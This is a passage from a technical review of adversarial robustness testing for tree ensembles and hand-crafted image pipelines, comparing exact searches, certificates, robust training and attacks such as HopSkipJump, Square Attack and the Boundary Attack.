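An attacker may not mind a change that is larger than necessary if it still goes unnoticed. But someone who uses that change to measure a model's robustness can seriously overestimate it. Zhang and colleagues also attacked a second set of boosted models, trained to resist small perturbations. The table compares average L-infinity changes for the two MNIST models.

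| Attack | Ordinary model | Robustly trained model | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.195 | 0.513 | 2.6-fold |
| HopSkipJump | 0.117 | 0.389 | 3.3-fold |
| Cube | 0.056 | 0.296 | 5.3-fold |
| Leaf-tuple | 0.029 | 0.290 | 10-fold |
| Exact | 0.014 | 0.270 | 19-fold |

HopSkipJump makes robust training look about three times as good as ordinary training, when the true figure is about 19 times. The weaker attacks understate the gain because they miss the very small changes that fool the ordinary model, and so greatly overestimate its robustness. The average change HopSkipJump found was 8 times the exact average on the ordinary model, but only 1.4 times on the robust one.

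Differences in sample size could distort these ratios. The figures cover 500 images for the ordinary model (50 for the exact method) and 5,000 for the robust model (at most 1,000 for the exact method). On another dataset, ijcnn, the leaf-tuple attack's average against the robust model was 0.025 over 5,000 inputs but 0.038 over 500, so the choice of sample can matter. For MNIST, however, the paper also gives exact averages over 50 images for both models. These are 0.014 for the ordinary model and 0.278 for the robust one, a 20-fold gain that is almost the same as before.

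A label-only attack can even rank two models' robustness in the wrong order. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump both make the ordinary webspam model look more robust than the HIGGS model. The exact smallest changes average 0.0008 for webspam and 0.004 for HIGGS, so the webspam model is about five times as fragile. The leaf-tuple attack ranks them correctly and takes at most 0.05 seconds per input.

### How fast exact answers have become

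The time needed for an exact answer varies greatly with the model. Zhang and colleagues needed 375 seconds per MNIST image. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of program on 10,000 MNIST images in 20 minutes, or 0.12 seconds each. Their task was easier because their boosted model only had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and they also stopped any search after a minute.

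The two papers also report conflicting results for forests. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the exact method was faster on random forests than on boosted trees for most datasets, including MNIST and HIGGS. Cascioli and colleagues found forests harder, and on six of their ten datasets the exact method reached a six-hour limit before it had tried all 10,000 inputs. Tree depth may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues' forests were at most 8 levels deep, while Cascioli and colleagues tuned the size of theirs.

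Cascioli and colleagues save time by learning from earlier searches. Attacks on the same ensemble tend to change the same few features. On MNIST, fewer than 10% of the pixels changed in more than 5% of the adversarial examples. The method runs a few hundred searches, counts how often each feature changes, and keeps only those that change most often, on average 19% of the total. It then holds the other features fixed, removes every branch that the input can no longer reach, and searches the smaller trees.

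Holding some features fixed made the exact method between 2.4 and 25 times faster, but the restricted search missed an average of 6.4% of the cases in which a full search would have found an adversarial example within the permitted distance. A mixed version reruns the full search whenever the restricted one fails, so it finds an adversarial example whenever the full search can. It is slower than the restricted search alone, with speed-ups over the full search ranging from almost nothing to about sevenfold. The example it returns may not be the closest one, because a closer one might change a feature that the restricted search held fixed.

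Research on counterfactual explanations has brought further progress. These explanations tell people, such as rejected loan applicants, the smallest change that would have reversed a decision. Finding that change for a tree ensemble is the same problem as finding the smallest perturbation, apart from extra rules about which changes are realistic. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) replaced the integer program with constraint programming, which works directly with the intervals between thresholds and rules out combinations that cannot occur together.

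The tests used ten datasets and ensembles of 100 trees up to 5 levels deep. For random forests that average their trees' scores, the method's median time to a proven minimum ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds, depending on the dataset, compared with 5.8 to 62 seconds for a leading integer program. Both methods solved more than 99% of cases within 15 minutes. Either can stop early and report the best change found so far and a lower bound on the size of the smallest change.

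If an evaluator has many inputs to check against one model, most of the work can be done in advance. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) converts a random forest into a single list of labelled boxes that gives the same answers, then arranges the boxes in a search tree. Each node of the search tree stores a box that encloses all the boxes below it. If that box is farther from the input than the best result so far, the search can skip everything inside it without missing the minimum. After this preparation, finding the exact minimum for forests of 100 trees of depth 5 took between a few milliseconds and a few tens of milliseconds. But the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the depth of the ensemble, and the tests covered only five tabular datasets.

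All the datasets in these two 2026 studies have fewer than 60 features, so the results don't show how quickly the new methods would handle an image model like the one for MNIST. On that model, the leaf-tuple attack took 0.2 seconds per image, and its average change was about twice the exact minimum.

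## When does a failed attack show that a tree ensemble is robust?

A failed attack never shows on its own that a tree ensemble is robust. If an attack finds no successful change to the input of size 0.05 or less, either none exists or the attack missed it. Proof requires an exact search or a certificate, and at least one of the two is practical for many tree ensembles. A failed attack is still evidence of robustness, and the evidence is stronger the more reliably the same attack finds small successful changes against similar models.

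### What each result proves

Suppose an attack changes an input's class with a perturbation of length 0.07, and a certificate shows that no perturbation of length 0.04 or less can change it. The smallest perturbation that changes the class is then longer than 0.04 and at most 0.07. If a second attack searches up to 0.06 and fails, the smallest perturbation could still be anywhere in that range. Failing to certify an input doesn't prove that it is vulnerable either, because a fast verifier may be unable to decide about an input that is robust.

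An attack and a verifier together bound the number of robust inputs in a test set. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 correctly classified inputs at one perturbation size. The attack fools the ensemble on 30 of them, and the verifier certifies 55 as robust. The number of robust inputs is then between 55 and 70, with 15 undecided. An evaluator who ran only the attack might report that 70% are robust, which is only an upper bound.

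Such figures have often been wrong for neural networks. According to *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), many of the hundreds of proposed defences failed against stronger attacks, including 13 published after researchers had issued guidelines for testing defences. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a way to test the attack itself. The evaluator makes a copy of the defended model, changed as little as possible so that it contains a known adversarial example, and runs the attack on the copy. If the attack misses the planted example, its failure on the original model is weak evidence of robustness. In a tree ensemble, the evaluator could plant an example by adding a small tree that changes the class in a single box near the input.

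### Three attacks on the same trees

In July 2026, Rajhans and Khawarey reported tests of random forests and XGBoost models that show how much the choice of attack matters for trees. They used four security datasets, covering phishing web addresses, two kinds of network traffic, and encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021). Each model had 100 or 200 trees. They scaled the features to a standard deviation of 1 and let the attacks change each feature by up to 0.3.

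Their robustness index is the average accuracy under attack over all perturbation sizes from zero to that maximum:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, with ε running from 0 to ε_max = 0.3.

The index is approximated from accuracy at ten perturbation sizes. A model that stays 98% accurate throughout scores 0.98, while one that drops from 98% to zero at a size of 0.15 scores 0.49. Because an attack can miss changes that would fool the model, the measured index is an upper bound on the true one for the same inputs.

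| Data (features) | Model | Accuracy, no attack | ZOO (scores) | HopSkipJump (labels) | Square Attack (scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (48) | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 (43) | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
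| | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 (83) | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

An evaluator who used only ZOO, the finite-difference attack, would wrongly conclude that the XGBoost model for phishing is almost impossible to fool. HopSkipJump can fool it using only labels, and Square Attack lowers the index much further. The difference between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost persisted when Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the experiments with five random seeds. Its average on each dataset was between 0.53 and 0.58, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035.

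The choice of attack also affects which model looks better. Under ZOO, XGBoost scores higher than the random forest on all four datasets, but under Square Attack it does so on only one. HopSkipJump and Square Attack produce different rankings of the two models on UNSW-NB15 and HIKARI-2021.

### Why large random steps work

ZOO's tiny steps rarely cross a threshold, so a tree ensemble's score usually does not change. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) instead makes random changes about as large as the limit allows, and needs no gradient. On images, it changes square patches. A row of security data has no patches, so there the attack in effect changes random groups of features.

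Suppose the correct class has a score of 0.9, and the predicted class changes when that score falls below zero. Three features each have a threshold 0.2 away, and crossing any one of them lowers the score by 0.4. A step of 0.001 in any of these features leaves the score at 0.9. A step of 0.3 in one of them lowers it to 0.5, so a score-based attack keeps that change and tries another feature. The second crossing lowers the score to 0.1, and the third lowers it to −0.3, which changes the class. An attacker who sees only labels would get the same label until the third crossing.

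This is why scores help when they are available. HopSkipJump avoids the problem by starting from an input in the other class and moving back towards the original, so labels are enough to attack the model. But it can find only where the boundary is, while a score-based attack can also find which changes move an input closer to it. On the small breast-cancer model in the previous section, however, the score-based Cube attack did worse than both label-only attacks.

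ZOO failed on XGBoost but partly succeeded on random forests. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to XGBoost's flat output and the forests' smoother boundaries, but a forest's output is also flat between thresholds. A likelier reason is that the forests' trees were deeper. On the phishing data, they could have up to 12 levels, compared with 6 for XGBoost's trees. A full tree with 12 levels has 4,095 splits, and one with 6 has 63. The forests' trees were probably not full, but a small step is more likely to cross a threshold when there are more of them.

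### How far the budgets limit the ranking

ZOO's poor result on the phishing data can't be due to having fewer queries, because it had 980 for each input and perturbation size, while Square Attack had 150. Giving ZOO more queries helped in only one of three comparisons. When Rajhans and Khawarey increased the number of steps from 20 to 200, XGBoost's index stayed at 0.920. In another test, they increased the share of features that ZOO examined from 12% to 100%, and the index stayed at 0.970. On UNSW-NB15, the second change lowered the index from 0.964 to 0.852, still far above Square Attack's 0.299.

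They conclude that the failure is intrinsic to XGBoost's flat surface. That is true for very small probes, but neither test varied the probe width. A probe wide enough to cross thresholds would get a different score and could give ZOO a usable gradient estimate.

The comparison between HopSkipJump and Square Attack is less reliable. HopSkipJump ran for 8 rounds with 20 random directions in each, although it normally starts with 100 and then increases the number. With 20 directions, its estimate of the direction perpendicular to a flat boundary would typically be off by about 40 degrees for 10 features and almost 70 degrees for 83. This fits the XGBoost results, where HopSkipJump came closest to Square Attack on the dataset with 10 features and did almost as badly as possible on one with 83. More queries would probably have narrowed the gap.

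HopSkipJump also ran on only 120 test inputs, versus 300 for the other two attacks. At that sample size, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The 0.012 difference between HopSkipJump and Square Attack on the phishing forest is therefore too small to interpret, but the 0.456 difference on HIKARI-2021's XGBoost model is large enough.

So the study is good evidence that ZOO is unsuitable for testing boosted trees, and that Square Attack is stronger than HopSkipJump at about 150 queries. It doesn't show which attack would be stronger with 5,000. It also doesn't show how robust the models are, because it includes no exact search or certificate, and Square Attack's 0.362 could be well above the true index.

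### How a certificate for trees works

The simplest certificate bounds each tree separately. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) find the worst leaf in each tree that any input within the permitted distance can reach, then add up the values of these leaves. If the total still favours the original class, no permitted change can alter the class.

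This can be too pessimistic, because there may be no single input that reaches all the worst leaves. Suppose a model has one feature and two trees, and it predicts the original class when the trees' total is positive. The input is 0.5, and the attacker can move it anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7.

| | Value at 0.4 or below | Value between 0.4 and 0.6 | Value above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
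| Tree 2 | 2 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Total | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |

The worst leaf is worth −1 in the first tree and −1.5 in the second. Their sum is −2.5, so the simple certificate fails. But no input can reach both leaves, because it would have to be below 0.4 and above 0.6 at once. The lowest total that any input can reach is 0.5, so the original class cannot change.

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) improves the certificate by checking which leaf boxes overlap. It builds a graph with one node for each leaf that the attacker can reach and connects two leaves if their boxes overlap. A single input can reach a set of leaves, one from each tree, if every pair in the set is connected. Checking pairs is enough because axis-aligned boxes all share at least one point if every two of them overlap, which isn't true of shapes such as discs, since three discs can overlap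 in pairs without sharing a point.

An exact search would check every possible set, which takes too long for large ensembles, so the method merges trees in small groups. With four trees, it might merge the first with the second and the third with the fourth, discard the combinations whose boxes don't overlap, and add the worst remaining total from each pair. This may still combine leaves that no input can reach together, but it rules out more impossible combinations than the simple certificate does. Merging the two pairs would give the exact answer. The evaluator can stop after any round and still have a valid bound.

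The evaluator uses binary search to find the largest distance that the method can certify, repeating the check at each distance tried. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) reports ten steps for this search.

An exact search can be manageable when there are few features. For K trees with n leaves each and d features, the number of combinations grows no faster than (2Kn)^d. For 100 trees with 8 leaves each and 2 features, that is about 2.6 million, while listing every choice of leaves would take 8¹⁰⁰ entries. Boosted stumps, which are trees with a single split, are easier still because each stump depends on only one feature. The evaluator can find the worst value of each feature separately and add up the results.

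### Certificates and attacks side by side

The table shows the average L-infinity distance and the time per input in tests by Chen and colleagues. The attack is the L-infinity version of the label-only method that minimises g. The last row is for a model trained to resist attack.

| Boosted model | Certificate (lower bound) | Exact | Label-only attack (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.208 (0.001 s) | 0.210 (0.012 s) | 0.221 (2.2 s) |
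| HIGGS | 0.0022 (1.3 s) | 0.0028 (68 min) | 0.015 (3.8 s) |
| Webspam | 0.0005 (0.4 s) | 0.00076 (47 s) | 0.027 (5.8 s) |
| MNIST | 0.011 (5.1 s) | 0.011 (6 min) | 0.070 (11 s) |
| MNIST, robustly trained | 0.253 (12.6 s) | 0.264 (10 min) | 0.367 (1.4 s) |

Most averages cover 500 inputs, but the exact averages for HIGGS and both MNIST models cover only 50. On webspam, the average distance found by the attack is about 35 times the exact average, while the average certified distance is about a third below it. The certificate was also faster to compute. Across all nine ordinary models in the study, the certified distance was 66% to 100% of the exact distance. An evaluator who has the model therefore has little reason to rely on a label-only attack alone.

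Andriushchenko and Hein report the same kind of comparison as an error rate, which counts inputs that the model already gets wrong and those that a permitted change can make it get wrong. For an ordinary boosted model that separates the digits 1 and 5, their Cube attack gave a lower bound of 59.1%, and the simple certificate gave an upper bound of 96.0%. The exact rate was 90.7%, so the attack missed vulnerable inputs that made up almost a third of the test set. For their robustly trained version, the lower bound was 1.3%, the upper bound was 1.4% and the exact rate was 1.3%. When the two bounds are this close, an evaluator can skip the exact search. On a robust model for all ten digits, that search took 5.5 days for the full test set, while the certificate took 4.6 seconds.

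A model can lack robustness around an input without being wrong there. Chandra and colleagues used the verifier by Chen, Zhang and colleagues to check a boosted model around 2,200 test inputs and found 258 where a small change altered the predicted class. In 35 of these cases, training examples of both classes lay within the same small distance, so we would expect a boundary there. In 137 cases, all the nearby training examples had the same class, which makes the change harder to justify. The other 86 had no nearby training examples.

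### Training trees to resist attack

Ordinary training can put a threshold very close to many examples. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen et al.) introduced a splitting rule that chooses each threshold by how well it works after an adversary has moved the training examples.

Suppose a tree has to separate eight payments by amount. The genuine ones are at 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.55, and the frauds are at 0.60, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.90. A threshold of 0.575 classifies all eight correctly, but if the adversary can move each payment by 0.1, those at 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 can cross it. A threshold of 0.375 misclassifies the genuine payment at 0.55, but no payment is close enough to cross it.

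Finding the exact worst case requires deciding separately for each nearby example whether to move it across, which takes too long in general. For boosted trees, the rule therefore checks only four cases and keeps the worst.

| Moves by the adversary | Correct with threshold 0.575 | Correct with threshold 0.375 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 7 |
| All nearby examples to the right | 7 | 7 |
| All nearby examples to the left | 6 | 7 |
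| Nearby examples swap sides | 5 | 7 |

An ordinary rule picks 0.575 because it gives 8 correct answers, while 0.375 gives 7. In the worst case, 0.575 gives only 5 correct answers and 0.375 still gives 7, so the robust rule picks 0.375. The actual method uses the model's training score instead of the number of correct answers.

More than 80% of the pixels in the MNIST digit images are fully black or fully white, with a value of 0 or 1. Andriushchenko and Hein found that most thresholds in an ordinary boosted model were very close to these two values, so a tiny change to a pixel can move it across one. In their robust model, trained to withstand changes of 0.3, almost all the thresholds were between 0.3 and 0.7.

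Chen and colleagues measured the benefit of robust splitting by attacking ordinary and robust models and comparing the average change needed to fool them. For models that separate the digits 2 and 6, the average rose from 0.168 to 0.406 with the label-only attack, a 2.4-fold gain, and from 0.064 to 0.315 with the exact search, a 4.9-fold gain. The label-only attack understated the gain on all five datasets where they could run both methods on boosted models, though only slightly on three. For the other six datasets they had only the attack's results, because the exact method ran out of time or their version of it could not handle more than two classes.

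Robust splitting can also lower accuracy. Accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.9% on HIGGS and from 96.5% to 88.0% on a dataset of RNA sequences, but stayed at 98.0% on MNIST. Because the splitting rule checks only four cases, it can underestimate what an adversary can do. Andriushchenko and Hein's training method instead uses the simple certificate to limit the worst possible loss. In their tests, it had a lower exact error rate under attack than the four-case rule on all ten datasets, including 12.5% against 31.2% on MNIST. Their MNIST trees were much deeper, which may explain part of that difference.

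### What robust training costs

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* compares eight methods on six datasets and uses exact search to measure accuracy under attack. On a card-fraud dataset, an ordinary random forest took 0.3 seconds to train and was 77% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 10% under changes of 0.00015. A forest trained with Groot, a later robust splitting method, took 2.5 seconds and was 76% accurate under attack. Andriushchenko and Hein's method was 78% accurate under attack but took 47 minutes to train.

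The study used changes sized to make an ordinary forest lose about a tenth of its accuracy, yet the ordinary forest in this comparison lost almost all of it. Its robustness must have depended heavily on its settings or on the data split. According to the study, a model can also appear robust by nearly always predicting the most common class. For example, an attack cannot change the output of a fraud detector that never reports fraud, but such a detector is useless. Overall accuracy can hide this problem, so an evaluator should also report how many frauds the model catches.

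Robust forests trained with Groot or with Chen and colleagues' splitting rule took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. Verification time also grew steeply with the depth and number of trees. Developers who try many settings have to train and verify a new model for each one, so the time adds up.

### Retraining on attacked examples

Another defence adds adversarial examples to the training data. Rajhans and Khawarey used Square Attack to generate enough examples to enlarge the training set by a quarter, then retrained their models. XGBoost's index on the phishing data under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The random forest's index fell from 0.769 to 0.720, but that drop may be partly noise, since the same forest had scored 0.793 in the main experiment.

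On UNSW-NB15, the forest's index rose from 0.184 to 0.340, but its accuracy was still only 7% at the largest perturbation size. XGBoost improved on the same dataset by between 0.045 and 0.081 under all three attacks, which suggests that its boundary did become slightly harder to attack.

The large gain on phishing is harder to trust because Square Attack produced both the training examples and the test. This can mislead, as Andriushchenko and Hein found when they retrained a boosted model for two types of traffic sign on examples from their Cube attack. The error rate under the same attack barely changed, from 5.8% to 5.7%, but the exact rate rose from 6.0% to 8.4%. Retraining did help a version with deeper trees, but the exact rate fell only from 19.7% to 13.3%, while the rate under the attack fell from 19.6% to 6.1%. In both cases the model had become better at resisting that attack than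 at resisting small changes in general.

### What a robustness test should report

A useful report first states the distance measure, the feature scaling, the perturbation sizes and the accuracy without an attack. It should then give results for several attacks that work differently. For trees, at least one should take large steps, and a label-only attack is also useful because it doesn't depend on the model's scores.

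*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends counting an input as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack succeeds on the first 50 of 100 inputs and another succeeds on the other 50. Each attack alone suggests that half the inputs are robust, but together they show that none are. The paper also recommends trying at least 10,000 random changes per input. If random noise succeeds more often than a white-box attack, something is wrong with the white-box attack.

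For each attack, the report should state the number of queries and starting points per input, and show whether the results were still improving when the attack stopped. On the HIGGS model described earlier, using many starting points reduced the average change by about 40%. If more queries or restarts keep finding smaller changes, the current figure reflects the limits set on the attack more than the model's robustness.

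Averages can also hide the most vulnerable inputs. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a figure such as 90% accuracy under attack does not describe the inputs that are easiest to attack. An evaluation should therefore report the smallest changes found as well as the mean.

An evaluator who has the model should try to certify every test input, then run an exact search on those that remain undecided, or on a random sample if there are too many. Attacks are still useful because one that succeeds within a certified distance would reveal an error in the verifier or in its copy of the model. An evaluator with only label access cannot run the certification or the exact search on a general tree ensemble. They can report that a given set of attacks found no successful change below a certain size within a certain number of queries, but this does not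 show that the model is robust.

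## Do hand-crafted image-recognition pipelines resist attack?

Hand-crafted pipelines are only slightly harder to attack than neural networks, and they make far more mistakes on ordinary images. In the most direct comparison, a label-only attack with up to 15,000 queries per image succeeded on 76% to 100% of images across nine pipelines, and on every image against a neural network trained on the same data. An attacker can also alter images to fool a neural network and then use them against a pipeline, although the most recent evidence for this is weaker than it appears.

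### From pixels to a class

A pipeline classifying a 64×64-pixel greyscale photograph of a truck might start by computing a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which records how strong the edges are in each direction. Here "gradient" means the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels, not the slope of a model's loss.

At each pixel, the HOG step takes the differences between the right and left neighbours and between the lower and upper ones. If these are 30 and 15 on the scale from 0 to 255, the strength is √(30² + 15²) = 33.5 and the angle is 26.6°. With six bins of 30° each, this pixel adds 33.5 to the first bin. Each cell of 8 by 8 pixels has its own histogram, and the photograph has 64 cells, so the result is 64 × 6 = 384 numbers.

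Many versions then group neighbouring cells into overlapping blocks and rescale each block, so that raising a photograph's contrast changes the numbers little. Blocks of 2 by 2 cells fit into the photograph in 49 positions, and each block holds 24 numbers, which makes 1,176 in all.

Another common choice is the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), which picks out distinctive points in the photograph, often more than 100, and describes the area around each with 128 numbers. The number of points varies between photographs, but the classifier requires a list of fixed length, so the pipeline adds an encoding step. A "bag of visual words" matches each description to the closest of a set of stock patterns, called visual words, and counts the matches for each pattern, as in the earlier example of a handwritten 1 and 7. With 2,500 visual words, every photograph becomes 2,500 counts. A Fisher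 vector keeps more detail by also recording how far the descriptions lie from the patterns.

The last step is a conventional classifier, such as a linear SVM with one weighted sum for each class.

Several of these steps block the gradients that a white-box attack would use. If the lower neighbour in the example gets two levels brighter, the angle becomes 29.5° and the pixel still counts towards the first bin. One more level takes the angle to 31.0°, and the pixel's whole contribution of 35.0 moves to the second bin. An attack can therefore use HOG's gradient at the starting point to predict the slow growth in edge strength, but not the jump between bins.

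Visual words block more small changes, because the counts stay the same until a description switches to another word or a distinctive point appears or disappears. Fisher vectors respond to smaller changes, but SIFT still either selects a point or ignores it. Rounding pixel values also hides changes smaller than one step. A tree ensemble as the final classifier adds its own thresholds.

### Why the attack works on pixels

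An attacker with access to the linear SVM's weights could easily calculate the smallest change to its 1,176 inputs that alters the class. But the attacker has to submit an image, and usually no image has exactly those features. Away from the edges of the photograph, each HOG cell belongs to four blocks, so no image could change the cell's entry in one block but not the other three. A bag of visual words has the same problem, because a photograph can only contain a whole number of copies of each word. The attacker would have to search for an image with features close to the calculated ones, and that image might not change the class.

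A label-only attack on the pixels avoids this problem because every altered input it queries is already an image. It treats the whole pipeline as a single function, c(x) = S(E(F(x))), where F computes the features, E encodes them and S is the classifier. The halving argument still holds because it uses only the returned class. Brunner (2022) makes the same point about filters placed in front of a neural network in his doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, where he notes that the attacker can count the filter as part of the classifier.

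### Nine pipelines and a neural network

Brunner attacked nine pipelines and a neural network trained on the same images. He used only ten ImageNet classes, such as golf balls and garbage trucks, because older pipelines are very hard to scale to all 1,000. The dataset had 12,894 training images and 500 validation images.

The pipelines combine three kinds of features with three classifiers. The features are SIFT with 2,500 visual words, SIFT with Fisher vectors, and HOG. The classifiers are a linear SVM, logistic regression (a linear classifier that produces probabilities) and AdaBoost. AdaBoost combines up to 50 decision trees, each trained with extra weight on the examples that earlier trees got wrong. The neural network is Inception-v3, a convolutional network that learns its own image filters.

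Brunner ran targeted attacks on 200 images, giving each a random target class and allowing 15,000 queries per image. An attack succeeded if it reached the target class with an L2 change below 25.89. Changing every pixel value by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 steps out of 255, produces an L2 change of that size. A careful observer can still spot it but can easily mistake it for random noise.

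Some pipelines hardly ever recognised a chain saw or a church. Brunner did not use these two classes as targets, because a class that a pipeline almost never returns would be hard to reach with an attack even if the pipeline is not robust.

### How biased sampling saves queries

The Boundary Attack's random sideways steps change every pixel independently. Brunner kept the algorithm but biased these steps towards changes that seemed more likely to succeed. He developed the biases on an Inception-v3 network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Against that network, the unbiased attack succeeded on 35% of images within 15,000 queries.

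The first bias is low-frequency noise. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so the attack draws smooth blobs of colour instead of independent specks. This alone raised the success rate to 70%, with a median of 7,649 queries.

The second is a mask that multiplies the noise at each pixel by the current difference between the altered image and the original. The attack therefore makes few changes where the two images already agree, since it would have to undo those changes later. The mask alone raised the success rate to 54%.

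The third bias uses a surrogate, a second neural network that the attacker can inspect. The attack calculates a gradient on the surrogate and shifts each random step slightly in that direction. A misleading gradient slows the attack, but it can still succeed where an ordinary transfer attack would fail. This bias alone raised the success rate to 49%. With all three biases, the attack succeeded on 94% of images, with a median of 3,906 queries.

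Brunner ran two versions of the attack against the pipelines. The simpler version uses low-frequency noise and the mask, and starts from the closest available image of the target class. The stronger version adds gradients from the ResNet-101 network and mixes several noise frequencies. To start closer to the original, it also cuts out the part of a target-class image that a network relies on most, such as a lion's face, and pastes a small copy onto the original.

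### How the pipelines fared

The table gives the accuracy on unaltered images, the share of attacks that succeeded within 15,000 queries, and the median number of queries.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Simpler attack: success (queries) | Stronger attack: success (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT words, logistic regression | 44% | 79% (2,507) | 82% (1,356) |
| SIFT words, SVM | 49% | 95% (2,442) | 97% (1,189) |
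| SIFT words, AdaBoost | 30% | 90% (1,525) | 97% (531) |
| SIFT Fisher, logistic regression | 43% | 76% (3,002) | 80% (1,578) |
| SIFT Fisher, SVM | 55% | 94% (2,188) | 93% (1,302) |
| SIFT Fisher, AdaBoost | 34% | 99% (1,407) | 98% (579) |
| HOG, logistic regression | 50% | 99% (1,309) | 97% (876) |
| HOG, SVM | 43% | 100% (1,157) | 99% (719) |
| HOG, AdaBoost | 36% | 87% (2,655) | 88% (1,490) |
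| Inception-v3 network | 91% | 100% (1,037) | 100% (610) |

The simpler attack needed more queries against every pipeline than against the network, but at most about three times as many. The stronger attack fooled two of the AdaBoost pipelines faster than it fooled the network. Blocked gradients don't explain these results, because visual words have flatter scores than Fisher vectors, yet the two were about equally robust with logistic regression or an SVM.

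SIFT with logistic regression resisted attack best, which Brunner found peculiar because logistic regression did very badly with HOG. These SIFT pipelines may have resisted because they seldom return certain classes. The version with Fisher vectors recognised none of the chain saws, 8% of the churches and 26% of the tench, yet tench was still a target class. If a pipeline rarely returns "tench", an attack will find few images near the original with that label.

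Low accuracy can also make a pipeline look easier to attack than it is. Brunner does not mention removing images that a pipeline already misclassified. If a pipeline with 43% accuracy spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would assign about 6% of the images to their target class before the attack began. With only 200 images per test, a success rate of 76% also has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The gap between 76% and 100% is too large to be due to chance, but a gap of a few points between two pipelines could be.

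Training a network to resist attack had a much larger effect than using older features. On the full 1,000-class task, the stronger attack succeeded on 94% to 99% of images against ordinary networks and on 45% to 52% against three networks trained for robustness. A fourth network, trained on weaker attacks, did little better than an ordinary one. The pipelines were tested on a different task, but none reduced attack success by nearly as much as the robust training did.

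### Are biases tuned on networks fair to older pipelines?

The comparison probably favours the pipelines, because Brunner tuned the attack on Inception-v3, the same architecture as the network in the table. He centred the stronger attack's mix of noise frequencies on the frequency that had worked best against that model, and warns that the mix has very likely overfitted to the model or to the test images. The surrogate gradients also came from a convolutional network. An attack tuned on SIFT or HOG might need fewer queries against pipelines that use them.

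The stronger attack still reduced the median number of queries against the pipelines by 33% to 65%, compared with 41% for the network. Brunner takes this as evidence that what fools a neural network also partly fools older pipelines. However, the stronger attack changed the starting images and the noise as well as adding gradients, so the test can't separate their effects. The closer starting images probably account for much of the gain. After 500 queries, the stronger attack's success rate against the pipelines was already 26% to 48%, compared with 6% to 21% for the simpler attack.

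Without a test of the unbiased Boundary Attack on the same pipelines, we can't tell how much the biases help there. Even if the biases suit the pipelines poorly, the pipelines are still vulnerable, because a better attack could only raise the success rates. But it is unclear whether SIFT with logistic regression is more robust than the network or whether this attack is just a poor match for it.

### What more training data did for the network

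Brunner also tested whether more training data would make the network as robust as the most robust pipelines. He took an Inception-v3 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes (about 1.2 million images) and used only its outputs for the ten test classes. Accuracy rose from 91% to 99%. The simpler attack still succeeded on every image, but the median number of queries it needed rose from 1,037 to 1,841.

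He then kept all 1,000 outputs and treated the other 990 classes as invalid answers. The median rose to 5,987 queries, and the success rate fell to 85%. Accuracy fell to 80%, because the network sometimes gave an ordinary image one of the 990 invalid classes.

Brunner concludes that more data can make a network about as robust as the best pipeline, but the extra data can explain only the first improvement. Both versions had the same training, so the second improvement came from the 990 additional classes that the attack had to avoid. The network also matched the best pipeline, SIFT Fisher vectors with logistic regression, only in the median number of queries. Under the stronger attack, the medians were 1,421 for the network and 1,578 for the pipeline, but the attack eventually succeeded on 99% of images against the network and 80% against the pipeline. For most uses, the network's accuracy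 of 80%, compared with the pipeline's 43%, would matter more.

### Do altered images transfer between model families?

A transfer attack avoids the long search by altering images to fool a substitute model, then trying them on the target. Papernot and colleagues tested how well this works between different kinds of model. They trained a neural network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the MNIST digits, then checked whether images altered to fool one model also fooled the others. All five models worked directly on pixels, without hand-crafted features.

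The decision tree was the easiest to fool, misclassifying 47% to 89% of the altered images, depending on the model used to make them. The neural network was the hardest, misclassifying 1% to 38%. Images made using logistic regression fooled the SVM 91% of the time and the tree 87%. Up to 44% of the altered images still fooled a majority vote among all five models.

The tree's lack of gradients did not protect it. Most of the changes were large. The attacks on the neural network, logistic regression and the nearest-neighbour classifier moved pixels by 0.25, or 64 steps out of 255, which is plainly visible. If most of the tree's thresholds were close to 0 or 1, as in Andriushchenko and Hein's ordinary boosted model, a shift of 0.25 would have crossed many of them, regardless of which model was used to choose its direction.

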